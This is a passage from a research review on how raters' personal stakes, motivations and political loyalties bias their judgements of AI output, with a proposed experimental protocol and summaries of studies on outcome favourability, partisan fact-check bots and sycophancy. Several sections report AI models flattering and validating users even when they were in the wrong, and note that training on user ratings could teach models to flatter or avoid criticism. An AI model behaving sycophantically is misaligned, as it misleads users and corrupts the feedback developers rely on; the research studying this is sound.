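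The model that best fitted the answers and response times included both a biased starting point and biased drift. The evidence was stronger for biased drift, which was estimated at 0.092 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.168). The starting-point bias was estimated at 0.051, with an interval from just below zero to 0.105. The brain scans also supported biased drift, because wanting to see a category increased the brain activity associated with it. This makes it less likely that people saw the images accurately and changed only their answers.

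*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* reports a similar result from a task in which people judged whether they were visiting a desirable or an undesirable factory. The best-fitting model again included both biases. The shift in the starting point was clear but very small, from a neutral 0.5 to 0.512 (interval 0.506 to 0.519).

These estimates need caution because the two biases have similar effects on choices, and an error in one can offset an error in the other. *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison* describes a group with an estimated starting-point bias to the left and drift bias to the right, but the group chose the left option no more often than the comparison group. The researchers suspected that neither bias was real. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* notes a related problem. Telling people to be accurate should change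 only how much evidence they require, but in some experiments it also changed the drift rate.

The model would not suit most ratings of AI output because it describes quick decisions, while a contractor may spend several minutes reading two long answers and opening their links. Signal detection is easier to apply, since it needs only a set of answers with known errors and a record of which answers each rater accepted.

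### What a record of choices cannot reveal

Developers often have a record of what users chose but have not controlled what the users wanted or knew. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied what one can learn about bias from such a record. Their results are proofs and simulations, with no human participants.

In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, such as different kinds of reply. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability, which the user has to learn from experience. He tends to choose options that seem to work, but sometimes tries others. An observer sees his choices but not whether they succeeded.

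A user with a *static bias* misperceives results at a constant rate, whatever he already believes. He perceives a real success as a success with probability $u$ and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds with probability $\mu$ therefore appears to succeed with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu).$$

Suppose a biased user recognises every success but mistakes a quarter of failures for successes, so $u = 1$ and $v = 0.25$. An option that works 60% of the time then seems to him to work 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time would have the same experiences with the same probabilities.

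Biechy and colleagues prove that two such users produce identical patterns of choices if they start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. A method that uses only their choices therefore can't reliably identify the biased user more accurately than guessing, however many choices it has. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, every method tested was right about half the time.

Strictly, the theorem shows that a biased user can look like an unbiased user in different circumstances. If "success" means that a reply satisfies the user, the biased user can also look like an unbiased user with different preferences, whom such replies satisfy more often. This is a more formal version of the problem with the man who prefers praise.

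In the theorem, the bias affects every option equally, so as long as $u$ is greater than $v$, it doesn't change which option seems best. A stake would probably favour some options over others, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose criticism gives the man what he needs 60% of the time and praise 50% of the time, but he mistakes a quarter of the failures of praise for successes. Praise then seems to work 62.5% of the time, and he comes to prefer it. His choices would look the same as those of a man for whom praise worked 62.5% of the time, and a developer who saw only their choices could not tell which man should get more praise.

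A bias that depends on the user's beliefs can be easier to expose. In Biechy and colleagues' model of confirmation bias, a user who expects an option to succeed tends to ignore its failures, more so as he becomes more confident. An observer can test for this by making the option fail repeatedly. A biased user keeps choosing it, whereas an unbiased one soon tries something else. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user is confident enough at the start, a long enough run of failures will distinguish the two with as small a chance of error as the observer wants. In one simulation, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. A version that left users free to choose took 27 rounds.

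Forced failures don't expose every static bias. If a user misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, he sees a forced failure as a failure, just as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would reveal other static biases, and whether a record of choices could reveal confirmation bias without any intervention.

They also acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The test has another limitation for research on stakes, because it detects people who ignore evidence against their beliefs, but they may hold those beliefs for reasons unrelated to a stake, such as habit.

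The simulations also suggest a less disruptive solution. An observer who could see the real outcomes as well as the choices could tell the two types of user apart. For ratings of AI output, the closest equivalent to real outcomes is a set of answers that researchers have already checked.

### A protocol for language-model outputs

Researchers could combine these methods in one experiment on ratings of AI output. Suppose an AI answers questions about which of two unfamiliar water pumps, A or B, uses less electricity. The correct answer follows from a data sheet, but working it out takes some effort.

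1. **Prepare the outputs.** For each of 40 pairs of pumps, a language model writes one correct answer and one with a planted error that reverses the conclusion. Pump A is better in half the pairs. The two answers are similar in length and style, and researchers check both.
2. **Assign stakes at random.** Before reading, a third of raters learn that they will earn £2 if pump A is better and nothing if B is better. Another third have the opposite stake. The remaining third earn £1 whichever pump is better, so they are disinterested but expect the same pay. Chance assigns each person separately, which avoids the weakness in Mayraz's sessions.
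3. **Keep ratings and payoffs separate.** The data sheet settles which pump is better, so no rating can change who receives the £2. Raters answer a few questions to show that they understand this.
4. **Give everyone the same information.** All raters see the same data sheet and the same answers, and have the same time to check them.
5. **Pay for accuracy.** Raters can earn a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer contains an error. At the end, a coin toss decides whether each person receives the bonus or the payment from step 2, for one randomly chosen pair of pumps. This removes the main reason to hedge, because neither payment can compensate for a disappointing result on the other.
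6. **Collect several kinds of rating.** For some pairs of pumps, raters see one answer, score it from one to seven and say whether it contains an error. For others, they see both answers and choose the better one, because developers usually train on comparisons.

Researchers would calculate the stake effect from the scores, and sensitivity and threshold from the judgements about errors. If the true effect is 0.35, half the effect in the worked example, they would need four times as many ratings, or about 576 independent ratings for each average.

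A stake effect in this experiment would be good evidence of motivated judgement, because raters would have no private knowledge about the pumps and would earn nothing by misreporting. Some people might still enjoy backing "their" pump, so the accuracy bonus should be large enough to make that costly. Thaler's one-cent penalty would be too small.

To measure strategic misreporting, researchers could add a group whose ratings do affect their pay. These raters would earn £2 if the answer that favoured their pump received the higher average score. If the stake shifts their ratings much more than it shifts the other groups' ratings, deliberate misreporting is the likely reason, although being able to influence the result might also make them care more about it.

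Another group of raters could learn their stake after reading the answers but before rating them, a condition the lawsuit experiment lacked. If only the raters who knew their stake before reading are biased, the bias probably arises during reading.

If no group shows a stake effect, the result would apply only to stakes of about this kind and size, because an author may care far more about her novel than about £2.

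The pump questions also have definite answers, unlike many questions that developers use human ratings for. Researchers could therefore ask every rater which reply is correct as well as which is more helpful. If the stake changes ratings of helpfulness but not judgements of correctness, raters are noticing the errors and still favouring the reply that suits them. A developer who collected only helpfulness ratings would not learn this.

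## How people rate AI output that concerns themselves

People usually rate an AI system's output more highly when it favours them. Large experiments have found this for decisions about the rater and for advice on the rater's own quarrels. Participants judged AI output, or output they believed came from an AI, so this evidence is closer to RLHF than the studies of lawsuits and wheat prices are. But none of the experiments had disinterested people rate the same outputs, so we can't tell whether participants liked the favourable outputs because of their stake or because anyone would have liked them.

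### An algorithm that passes or fails the rater

In an early demonstration, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who should receive its Masters qualification. The qualification gives access to exclusive tasks, which often pay more, so participants had a material stake in the decision. It also marks someone as a good worker, so their self-image was at stake too.

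Each worker read a description of the algorithm, passed a quiz about it, predicted their own result and submitted their worker ID. The researchers then told them that the algorithm had checked their work history and that they had passed or failed. There was no algorithm, and the researchers assigned results at random. Of the 579 workers in the analysis, 292 were told they had passed and 287 that they had failed. The workers then rated the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale before the researchers told them the truth.

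Workers who failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair than workers who passed (95% interval 0.82 to 1.26). Wang and colleagues also varied how biased the algorithm appeared. Half the workers read that it made errors at nearly the same rate for every group, about 6%. The others read that it got 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women wrong, with similar gaps by age and race. Workers who read about this bias rated the process only 0.41 points less fair than those who did not (0.18 to 0.64).

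According to Wang and colleagues' statistical model, a worker who expected to pass and did would rate the biased algorithm about 4.5, while a similar worker who failed would rate the unbiased algorithm about 3.9. In this example, passing more than made up for evidence that the algorithm treated other people unequally.

Even workers who expected to fail rated the process as less fair when they failed (p = .02). A worker who knew her work was excellent might reasonably have given a low rating after failing, because the result was evidence that the algorithm made mistakes. This explanation fits the 426 workers who expected to pass, but it fits the other 153 less well. If a worker expected to fail, a failing result matched her own view and should have made her trust the algorithm more than a passing one.

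Even this is inconclusive, because people can expect to fail without thinking they deserve to. One woman who had read about the biased algorithm expected to fail because she was over 54 and female, so failing would have confirmed to her that the algorithm was unfair.

The ratings may also have been partly tactical. The workers believed the site was still testing the algorithm, so someone who had failed could have given it a low rating, hoping the site would drop it. Nothing in the experiment discouraged this, because the $1.50 payment did not depend on the answers.

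Wang and colleagues found that the ratings of workers with more than a bachelor's degree hardly depended on the result, and they suggest that education helps people think beyond their own interests. But only 70 workers had that much education, and this was one of 22 such interactions in the same analysis, of which about one in 20 would look significant by chance. Developers would therefore be taking a risk if they assumed that highly educated raters are unaffected by a stake in the result.

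Some researchers had proposed using feedback from users to check whether algorithms are fair. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone doing this must measure how the result each user received affects that feedback. The same warning applies when users rate a chatbot's assessment of their own work.

### Favourable results in later studies

*Outcome favourability* is whether a decision benefits the person it concerns, and outcome favourability bias is the tendency to judge a decision-maker by it. In *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), 929 adults in Germany went through four imaginary allocations: tasks at work, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants stated their preferences and waited while an AI supposedly weighed them against those of 40 other people. They got what they had asked for in two of the four cases, chosen at random.

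A favourable result raised ratings of the result's fairness by about 1.44 points on a five-point scale, ratings of the process's fairness by 0.83, and trust in the AI by 0.65. Some participants received a brief or technical explanation of how the AI had decided, but this made no difference to any of the ratings.

An allocation system is meant to give people what they want, so getting a garden plot is some evidence that the system works. But it is weak evidence about how the system treated the other 40 people, and even weaker evidence about whether the procedure was fair. The 0.83-point effect on the process rating is therefore harder to justify than the larger effect on the result rating.

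The participants in this experiment knew that the decisions would not affect them. Imagining a stake may be enough to change people's ratings, as role-playing was in the lawsuit experiment. Or people may think better of any system that grants a request, whoever made it. The researchers could have tested this with a group who watched someone else be given or refused a garden plot.

In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) studied the real allocation of presentation or project topics to 329 students in 39 university courses. Some lecturers said they would allocate the topics themselves, and others said that an AI would do it. In fact, the same simple matching algorithm, which was not an AI system, allocated the topics in every course.

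Students rated fairness and trust similarly whether they thought a lecturer or an AI had made the decision. The fairness data were about five times more likely if the lecturer or AI label had no effect than if it had one. Assuring students that the process was fair also made no difference. Their ratings closely followed how favourable they found their own topic.

This last result is weaker evidence than the experiment with imaginary allocations, because favourable topics were not assigned at random. Students also rated favourability and fairness in the same survey, so a student who was in a bad mood or disliked the course might have given low ratings for both.

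### Replies that take the user's side

Conversational AI systems often give advice, which can favour a user by telling him he was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiments on this, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. They first found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on how such replies affect users.

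In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in one of four disputes. Cheng and colleagues adapted these from posts on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In each case the readers had voted against the poster, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants, who did not know about the vote, read a reply that either affirmed their imagined actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. They also wrote a message to the other person.

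In one of the two experiments, the researchers also varied the style of the reply, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the other, they also varied its apparent source by telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them.

In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-round live chat with a model that either validated their actions or disapproved of them. Cheng and colleagues checked that the validating model affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

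The table gives the estimated effect of a validating reply compared with a disapproving one. All the ratings use seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
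| Willingness to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Validating replies scored roughly 9 to 15% higher for quality, and people said they were more likely to come back to whoever or whatever wrote them. Every effect in the table is statistically significant. The 95% intervals for the effect on quality ratings are 0.30 to 0.97 and 0.56 to 1.25 for the imagined conflicts, and 0.27 to 0.66 for the real ones.

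Participants often described the validating models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only echoed the participants' own views. This fits Kunda's account of motivated judgement, in which people look for reasons that would satisfy an outsider. An objective adviser's agreement is such a reason. If raters sincerely see flattery as objectivity, a developer can't solve the problem just by telling them to choose the more objective reply.

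However, a person who already thought he was in the right would also have reason to trust a reply that agreed with him, even without wishful thinking, as the earlier calculation about trust in a source shows. In the experiment that varied the apparent source, the adviser's validation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. But the researchers did not assign those perceptions at random, so some people may have called the adviser objective because it had already convinced them.

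Deliberate misreporting is a less likely explanation. Participants had nothing obvious to gain from calling a reply better than they thought it was, and no rating could change the advice they had already received.

### What strangers would have thought

Participants were randomly assigned replies, so the difference between the replies caused the difference in ratings. The results do not show whether the rater's stake affected the ratings, because nobody rated the same replies as an outsider. Every participant took the role of the user, in a conflict they either imagined or recalled.

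In the live chats, users rated validating conversations 0.46 points higher for quality than disapproving ones. The stake effect is this gap minus the same gap in ratings by strangers who read the same conversations. It would be zero if strangers also rated the validating conversations 0.46 points higher, and 0.76 if they rated the disapproving ones 0.30 points higher.

For the imagined conflicts, Reddit readers with no part in the dispute had voted that the poster was in the wrong, so they would probably think a reply that took his side had reached the wrong verdict. But they voted on his behaviour, not on the reply, and a person can disagree with a reply and still think it is kind, clear and helpful. There was no vote on the real conflicts, and some of those users may have been right.

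Most people may also enjoy reading text that affirms someone else. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality, so friendly wording alone doesn't explain why validating replies scored higher. But a disapproving reply can be friendly in tone and still be unpleasant for any reader, because someone is being told off.

Validating replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A stranger might rate them lower for leaving it out, while someone who had just been in the quarrel might not miss it. If so, the effect of having a stake could be larger than the gap among users.

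### Liking praise or disliking criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared validation only with disapproval, so they can't tell whether people rated welcome replies generously or unwelcome ones harshly. They considered using a neutral reply as a comparison but found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

In a user study of AI in everyday tasks, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of an assistant. On average, participants rated the objective assistant 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But they rated the ordinary assistant about as highly as both sycophantic ones on respect, satisfaction and trust. This suggests that users penalise an assistant for being blunt more than they reward it for extra flattery.

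The ordinary assistant is an imperfect neutral baseline, though. Cheng and colleagues found that leading models already affirm their users more than people do, so an ordinary model may get most of the benefit of flattery, and adding more might make little difference.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a related comparison in which 1,099 people talked through conflict scenarios. After one conversation, people who had used a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and were just as willing to consider the other person's perspective. The questions differed from those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where people judged whether they themselves had been in the right. Still, the result fits the idea that the large effect on users' judgement came partly from disapproving replies changing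 their minds, and not only from validation making them surer of their views.

Training on users' ratings would teach a model to avoid saying unwelcome things if users mainly mark down criticism, or to add compliments if they mainly reward praise. Developers may find it harder to spot a model that avoids criticism, because its replies need not sound flattering.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write replies to conflict scenarios at five levels of validation. Participants rated how sycophantic each reply seemed, and how warm, competent and trustworthy the AI was. If people with and without a stake in the conflict both rated such a series, researchers could see at which level their judgements began to differ.

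### Choosing between assistants

Each of Cheng and colleagues' participants dealt with only one kind of adviser, but developers usually train on comparisons. The paper on sycophancy and human interaction also reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, in random order and without labels. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance.

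People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. This gives some support to the view that raters with a stake in the result want something different from other raters and aren't simply mistaken. A person is the best judge of whether an assistant is easy for them to talk to, and may choose it for that reason while knowing that another gave better advice.

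The result also suggests a different reading of the remarks about "objective" models. Cheng and colleagues' participants had no other adviser to compare theirs with. Seeing three assistants side by side may make it easier to notice that one of them agrees with everything. But people explained their choice after making it, and nobody checked which advice was the most objective.

Nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two assistants. Wanting to keep talking to an assistant is also different from thinking its answers are better. A developer who collected only the choices would not know which judgement the users had made.

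### Real conflicts and imagined ones

The gap in quality ratings was smaller for real conflicts (0.46 points) than for imagined ones (0.64 and 0.90). If a stake distorts judgement, a bigger stake should distort it more, so the gap should have been larger for real conflicts. Hutmacher and colleagues expect motivated reasoning to be strongest when a question touches a person's identity, and a person's own quarrel should do that more than a story from Reddit.

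The difference is not very certain. The live-chat estimate is 0.18 below the style experiment's estimate, with a standard error of about 0.20 for that difference. It is 0.44 below the apparent-source experiment's estimate, which is a little over two standard errors. The safest reading is that real conflicts did not produce a larger effect.

The experiments also differed in ways that could hide the effect of a bigger stake. People who imagined a conflict read a single reply, while people in the live chats could explain themselves over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues chose the imagined disputes because the poster seemed to be in the wrong, so validating the poster was a mistake by the Reddit readers' standards. In the real disputes, validation may often have been reasonable.

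People also knew far more about their own conflicts. They had memories and settled opinions to draw on, while someone who has only read a short story about a dispute has little to go on except the reply. Validation raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.03 points in the live chats, compared with 1.55 and 2.07 for the imagined conflicts. If people rate a reply highly partly because it has convinced them, a smaller change in belief should lead to a smaller gap in ratings, whether or not the rater has a stake.

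The comparison is therefore not good evidence against motivated judgement. But it does remove an argument for it, because the size of the effect in the live chats can't be attributed to the participants' personal involvement.

### Bystanders and people who must act on advice

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that compares bystanders, who only evaluated advice, with decision-makers, who had to decide whether to follow it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. That preference was weaker when the decision felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

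When people did not have to follow a health plan, they rated plans from an AI as highly as plans from a person. But they were more willing to adopt a plan that a person had recommended. A contractor with no stake in a piece of health advice could therefore respond to it differently from a patient.

The meta-analysis is the closest the research comes to a general comparison between interested and disinterested judges, but it doesn't measure the effect of having a stake. It compares human advice with AI advice, and neither is necessarily closer to what the judge wants to hear. A patient deciding on treatment mostly wants advice that works, so her stake may make her more careful about accuracy rather than biased toward a particular answer.

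The two groups also answered different questions, since bystanders judged content while decision-makers accepted or rejected a recommendation. A person might think two plans equally good but still follow the one from a doctor, because she can ask the doctor questions or hold him responsible if it goes wrong. To isolate the effect of the stake, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question.

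Not all experiments on people who imagined or received advice and decisions about themselves fit the general pattern. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated a reply 0.64 points higher for quality when they thought a person had written it, which fits the meta-analysis. But the students who received course topics did not care whether a lecturer or an AI had allocated them, perhaps because allocating topics is fairly mechanical and they thought either could do it well.

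In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI, but the label had no significant effect on how much validating replies convinced them that they were in the right. A rater's general distrust of AI may therefore lower all her scores without making her any less easily swayed by flattery.

### The experiment that is missing

A limited search of recent papers found no experiment that randomly gave some raters a stake in the result and had raters with and without a stake score the same language-model outputs. One may exist, but it is not among the well-known work on sycophancy.

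Morabito and colleagues' study of expectations has part of the design needed to measure how a rater's stake affects ratings. Members of the research team scored a sample of the work that participants had produced with a model. They did not know which model the participant had used, what description of it the participant had read, or how GPT-5 had scored the work. But the study varied what participants expected, not what they stood to gain. The two sets of ratings also can't be compared directly, because participants rated the model and the researchers scored the finished work.

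The same study shows that the subtraction can produce a gap even when the rater has no stake. GPT-5 gave work made with GPT models an average of 3.85, and the human raters gave it 3.52. For work made with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. GPT-5's scores were therefore higher than the human scores by 0.33 points for its own family and by 0.16 for the other, a difference of 0.17. GPT-5 gained nothing from the scores. It may have favoured a style like its own, or the difference may be chance. A similar gap between an author and a stranger could come from taste as well as from a stake.

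Researchers could make the missing comparison with little change to Cheng and colleagues' methods, by randomly assigning people to different roles in the imagined conflicts. In a dispute about a man who kept a friend waiting out of spite, for example, some participants would imagine being the man, some would imagine being the friend, and others would read as outsiders. All would rate the same replies. A reply that takes the man's side would support the first group against the second, so a general liking for affirming text could not explain a difference between their ratings.

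For the real conflicts, researchers could show each finished conversation to a stranger and ask for the same ratings. Strangers would know less about the conflict than the users did, so this design could not separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of knowing more. It would still show whether readers in general prefer validation or only the users do.

The live-chat estimate of 0.46 has a standard error of about 0.10, based on 800 people. If strangers' ratings varied as much as users' did, adding ratings from 800 strangers would give an estimate of the stake effect with a standard error of about 0.14. The researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 points. If only half of the 0.46-point gap came from the user's stake, they would need about 4,700 people in total for the same chance of detecting it.

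## How people rate AI answers on questions where they take a side

Loyalty to a political party could give raters a stake in AI answers about politics. Experiments suggest that people's party affects how they judge such answers, though often only modestly. None clearly shows that loyalty is the reason, because researchers can't assign people to a party at random.

People in different parties also tend to differ in what they believe, which sources they trust and what they know. For example, a Republican may rate an answer in favour of school vouchers highly because he wants it to be true, because he trusts the newspaper it cites, or because he knows families who use vouchers. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

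Researchers can randomly assign which answer people read, or what people are told about the AI that wrote it. Tappin and colleagues' objection to such designs still applies, though, because the change may affect judgements for reasons other than loyalty.

### Slant that both parties see

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of how partisans judge AI answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how they put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked Americans to judge the slant of the answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each. The raters compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them,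 so a company's reputation could not affect their judgements.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. Overall, people saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's.

Democrats thought the answers favoured their own side, whereas loyalty alone should have led each party to see a slant towards the other. A Washington Post test of which side's arguments each chatbot presented suggests that Democrats were responding to something in the text. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that about 80% of ChatGPT's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while about 93% of Gemini's gave both sides.

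The remaining gap between the parties has several possible explanations. People may judge an answer's slant by how far it is from their own views, so the same answer looks further left to a conservative. Republicans may also want to find bias, or may exaggerate it to pressure AI companies. Paying raters for accuracy would not help researchers choose between these explanations because, as Hall points out, contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer.

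Developers train on judgements of quality rather than slant. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports on a later round of the research, from late summer 2025. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did. A stake in the result would push ratings in this direction. But all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher.

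Hall concludes that Americans generally prefer neutral answers on contentious questions to ones that match their own views. This conclusion depends on who decided which answers were neutral. If the same people judged both slant and quality, some may have called an answer neutral because they agreed with it, just as Cheng and colleagues' participants called validating models "objective". Their preference for neutral answers would then partly be a preference for answers they agreed with.

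The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. People found the resulting answers less biased and better, and the Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived left-leaning bias most among Republicans. But the answers had also moved towards Republicans' views and away from Democrats', so Democrats' ratings are a better test of whether people value neutrality.

Research on political conversations is less encouraging. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues describe three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. PsyPost quotes their conclusion that people show a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI", and reports that people enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation. The results may differ because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants read answers to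 a set list of questions, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with what the user has just said, and a user who has stated an opinion may have more to defend.

The gap in quality ratings fits the view that raters want different things. A voter who thinks the death penalty is unjust can reasonably prefer an answer that gives the reasons for her view. But the results are also consistent with motivated judgement, or with partisans deliberately overrating their own side's answers.

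### Fact-checks from bots on the left and right

Differences in values are a less plausible explanation when people judge whether something happened. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether people accept a fact-check more readily from a chatbot aligned with their politics.

The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot from the same model, GPT-5.1. Each bot was instructed to express its side's principles and could search only fact-checking sites such as Snopes and news sites on its own side. Participants were not told that the bots had a political leaning, but they saw examples of the outlets each one used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot. Most participants recognised which way each bot leaned.

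Each participant rated eight political headlines on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust", discussed them with a bot and rated them again. Half the headlines were false, and half favoured one party and half the other. In the first study, 412 Americans used one of two bots for four headlines and the other bot for the rest, in random order. In the second, 293 Americans chose one bot for all eight.

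The table shows the average change in trust after the bot gave its verdict.

| Headline and verdict | First study (both bots) | Second study (chosen bot) |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved towards the bot's verdict whether it was right or wrong, and the bot's politics made little difference. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot was on the participant's political side. A randomly chosen rating change from participants with such a bot would be larger than one from the other group only 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller. For false headlines, the perceived distance between the participant's politics and the bot's had no significant effect.

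The bot's politics mattered more for true headlines that were far from the participant's politics. When a bot confirmed one of these headlines, trust rose less if the participant saw the bot as politically distant than if she saw it as only moderately distant. For example, a liberal might be unconvinced when a right-leaning bot confirms news that is good for Republicans. Loyalty could explain her caution, but a partisan source's word is also weaker evidence when the news suits its own side, so an independent might be just as cautious.

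He and colleagues also write that in the second study, trust in false headlines fell less when the headline suited the participant, which would support motivated judgement. But under their definition of political distance, the sign of their reported coefficient implies the opposite, so this result needs clarification.

Political views had a much clearer effect on which bot people chose. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals chose the left bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot. Loyalty can't fully explain these choices, because 75.4% of moderates also chose the left bot, perhaps because they trusted its outlets more.

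The choice of bot affected how accurate the fact-checks were. Across the two studies, the left bot correctly labelled 88 to 91% of true headlines and 90 to 91% of false ones, compared with 80 to 86% and 85 to 91% for the right bot. Since people tended to follow wrong verdicts too, picking the right bot over the left one made someone a little more likely to be misled, even if they judged its answers without bias.

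These results count against the idea that partisans simply reject what the other side's AI tells them. Differences in trust in news sources best explain which bot people chose, though some people may have wanted verdicts they agreed with. Participants received a flat payment, so they had no financial reason to lie or to be honest. They also rated headlines before and after a fact-check, not the quality of the fact-check itself, and a person can accept a verdict while disliking the bot that gave it.

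An earlier experiment suggests that party matters more when the truth is unclear. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that, among true headlines the AI was unsure about, participants were less likely to believe those that went against their politics. This pattern did not appear for true headlines that the AI identified correctly. The AI's uncertainty probably didn't cause the pattern, which was about as strong among people who chose not to see the fact-checks. Headlines that were hard for the AI may also have been hard for people. Kunda's theory predicts that wishes matter more when there is little evidence, but prior beliefs should also matter more then.

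### Warning people that the AI favours the other side

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed what people believed about the AI's political bias. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to change their mind.

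Before the conversation, participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read nothing about ChatGPT, and another read a mild, general caution about bias in AI. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, so Republicans read about a left-wing bias and Democrats about a right-wing one. The fourth read a similar warning that added details about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

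Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who had read no warning, but by only 0.86 points among those who had read the stronger warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% interval 16 to 40%). The lighter warning reduced persuasion by 23% (9 to 35%). The share of people who gave up their belief completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. The general caution had almost no effect.

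People who read the stronger warning also rated the AI's arguments as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. This measure is the closest to a rating used in training. But the AI replied to what each person said, so the groups did not rate identical arguments.

The transcripts suggest how the warning worked. People who had read the stronger version wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, and it resembles what Taber and Lodge found. However, another AI model rated how argumentative each person was, so the finding that they argued more depends on that model's judgement.

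Because the warning was randomly assigned, differences in prior beliefs can't explain the results. But people who read it also learned that the adviser was trained on skewed sources, which should make even someone with no party affiliation trust it less and question it more.

Researchers could separate loyalty from this reasonable doubt by warning some people that ChatGPT favours *their own* party. If those people became just as sceptical, they would be treating the warning as information about reliability; otherwise, loyalty would be a better explanation. The experiment had no such group, and the general caution is a poor substitute because it didn't specify a direction of bias and included a statement that companies try to reduce it.

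If loyalty explained the effect, the warning should have affected the strongest partisans most. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in its effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people who felt more and less hostile to the other party. The effect also appeared whether or not the mistaken belief matched the participant's party line. These results are some evidence against the loyalty explanation, but the researchers chose the sample size to detect the overall effect, so they could easily have missed differences between smaller groups.

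The experiment provides some evidence of motivated judgement, but people may instead have been responding reasonably to new information. Some may also have refused to admit that a supposed opponent had persuaded them, which would be a kind of misreporting.

A model's name can divide people even without a warning. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1,671,841 fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity. They also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. They report that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but that Perplexity's name caused no such split.

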